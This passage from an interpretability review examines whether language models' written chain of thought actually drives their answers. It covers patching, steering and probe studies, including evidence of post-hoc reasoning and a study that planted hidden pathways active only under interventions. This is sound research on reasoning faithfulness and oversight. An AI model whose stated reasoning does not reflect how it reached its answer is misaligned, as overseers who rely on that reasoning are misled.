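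However, the models did not write the reasoning in any of these tests, so the tests cannot show whether a model uses its own reasoning. For these questions, the researchers supplied background facts and evidence where available, along with the cue "Let's think step by step". For another data set, TruthfulQA, the supposed chain of thought was only that cue, so the near-total bypass they report there is unsurprising. On 20 arithmetic word problems with supplied solutions, an older chat model, DialoGPT-large, had scores from 0 to 0.87.

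Averaging over layers also lowers the index. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that the network may read the chain in an early layer and move the information to other tokens, so patching the chain at a later layer has no effect even though the chain influenced the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane saw this pattern in Qwen3-4B, where a patch that worked at layer 8 had no effect at layer 20.

### Moving states into a run without reasoning

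Patching can also work in the opposite direction, by adding states from a run with reasoning to a run without it. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For both Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, they moved features between two runs of the same model on the same arithmetic word problem.

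Moving as few as two features in the larger model raised the log probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2 in one setting, which makes the answer about 25 times more likely. The smaller model showed no reliable gain. But in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the runs. The researchers take this to mean that useful information is spread over many features, but it could also mean that the gain has little to do with the features that reasoning changes. They trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so features with the same number in the two runs may not correspond unless the same autoencoder encoded both states.

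The study has little bearing on whether stated reasoning drives the answer. Its "chain-of-thought" prompt puts three worked examples before the problem, and the researchers patched only the prompt's last token, at layer 2. So the experiment measures how worked examples affect the model before it writes any reasoning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the hidden state at one token of a chain the model had written and substituted it for the last prompt token's state in a run that asked for an immediate answer. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the correct answer. For each question, they then averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and turned the direct run's state to point in the resulting direction.

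Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with written reasoning. The method can't solve new problems, because choosing the successful states requires the correct answer. Averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at about the level of direct answers. The experiment shows that a chain's hidden states can contain enough information to produce the right answer in another run, even when the chain itself ends in a wrong one. That information may have had no effect in the run it came from.

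### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a hidden state. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. They took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged them for the questions the model went on to answer yes and for those it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, w. The probe scored new questions by how closely their hidden states pointed along w.

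The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
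| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where writing a chain of thought helped most. This suggests that the model works out more of those answers as it writes.

The prompt completely determines the hidden state at its last token. If the probe predicts the answer almost perfectly from that state, then H(Y|X) is low, and the chain can add little predictive information. The probe also shows that the network holds information about the answer in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it.

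To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of w to its hidden states as it wrote. As a control, they added equally large vectors at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control did in every combination of model and task. The control also changed many answers. Its rate levelled off at about half, as expected if the model were guessing between yes and no.

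Steering therefore shows that this direction affects the answer, but not that the model had settled on an answer beforehand. The probe reads the state at the last token of the prompt, but the experimenters changed only the states of later tokens, including the answer tokens. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly, and suggest stopping the steering before the model reaches them.

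The steered model's written reasoning gives some indication of how the steering affected its answer. In one case, the model stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and answered a sports question accordingly, so the steering could have affected the answer through that false statement. In other cases, the model stated true premises and gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that the steering affected the answer without going through the text.

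Misleading reasoning can change an answer even when a probe could predict that answer before the model wrote anything. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronisms task, where every probe had an AUC of at least 0.988, replacing the chain with misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers in all five models.

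Other work also suggests that successful prediction doesn't guarantee successful steering. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a final answer would be correct, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. It cautions that a direction that predicts well may not be the best one for steering.

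### States the model may never enter

Like edits to the text, interventions inside the network can create states that the network would never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three commonly used methods produced unnatural states.

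An altered internal state that differs from natural ones is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference. But if the difference activates a pathway that normally stays idle, the experiment can mislead by producing the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training term that keeps altered states close to natural ones, but they present this as a first step.

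Researchers who patch or steer reasoning have several ways to address the objection that their interventions change answers by damaging the model. Cox and colleagues point to their control vectors, and argue that a model with damaged reasoning wouldn't invent coherent false premises to support its new answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotate a state without changing its length. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues subtract the effect of control patches, but concede that some distortion may remain. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only answers that match a prediction. These precautions make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker against a hidden pathway, which would also give the predicted answer.

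In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether they could be detected. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only under certain interventions. The distance between a patched state and natural ones didn't reliably show which successful interventions depended on the pathways. On a pronoun task, the common distance measures did worse than chance.

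Their detector restricts later neurons to the values they take in normal runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, and none that replaced a whole hidden state, the method Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used. This is reassuring, but the tasks involved grammar and pronouns, with no chain of thought. The detector also flagged at most 2.6% of successes that relied on planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

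Methods that search for an effective direction deserve more suspicion. When Liu and Chen trained a direction on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through those pathways. Mehrafarin and Konstas also selected by outcome, building their directions from states already known to produce the right answer, so their directions could have the same problem.
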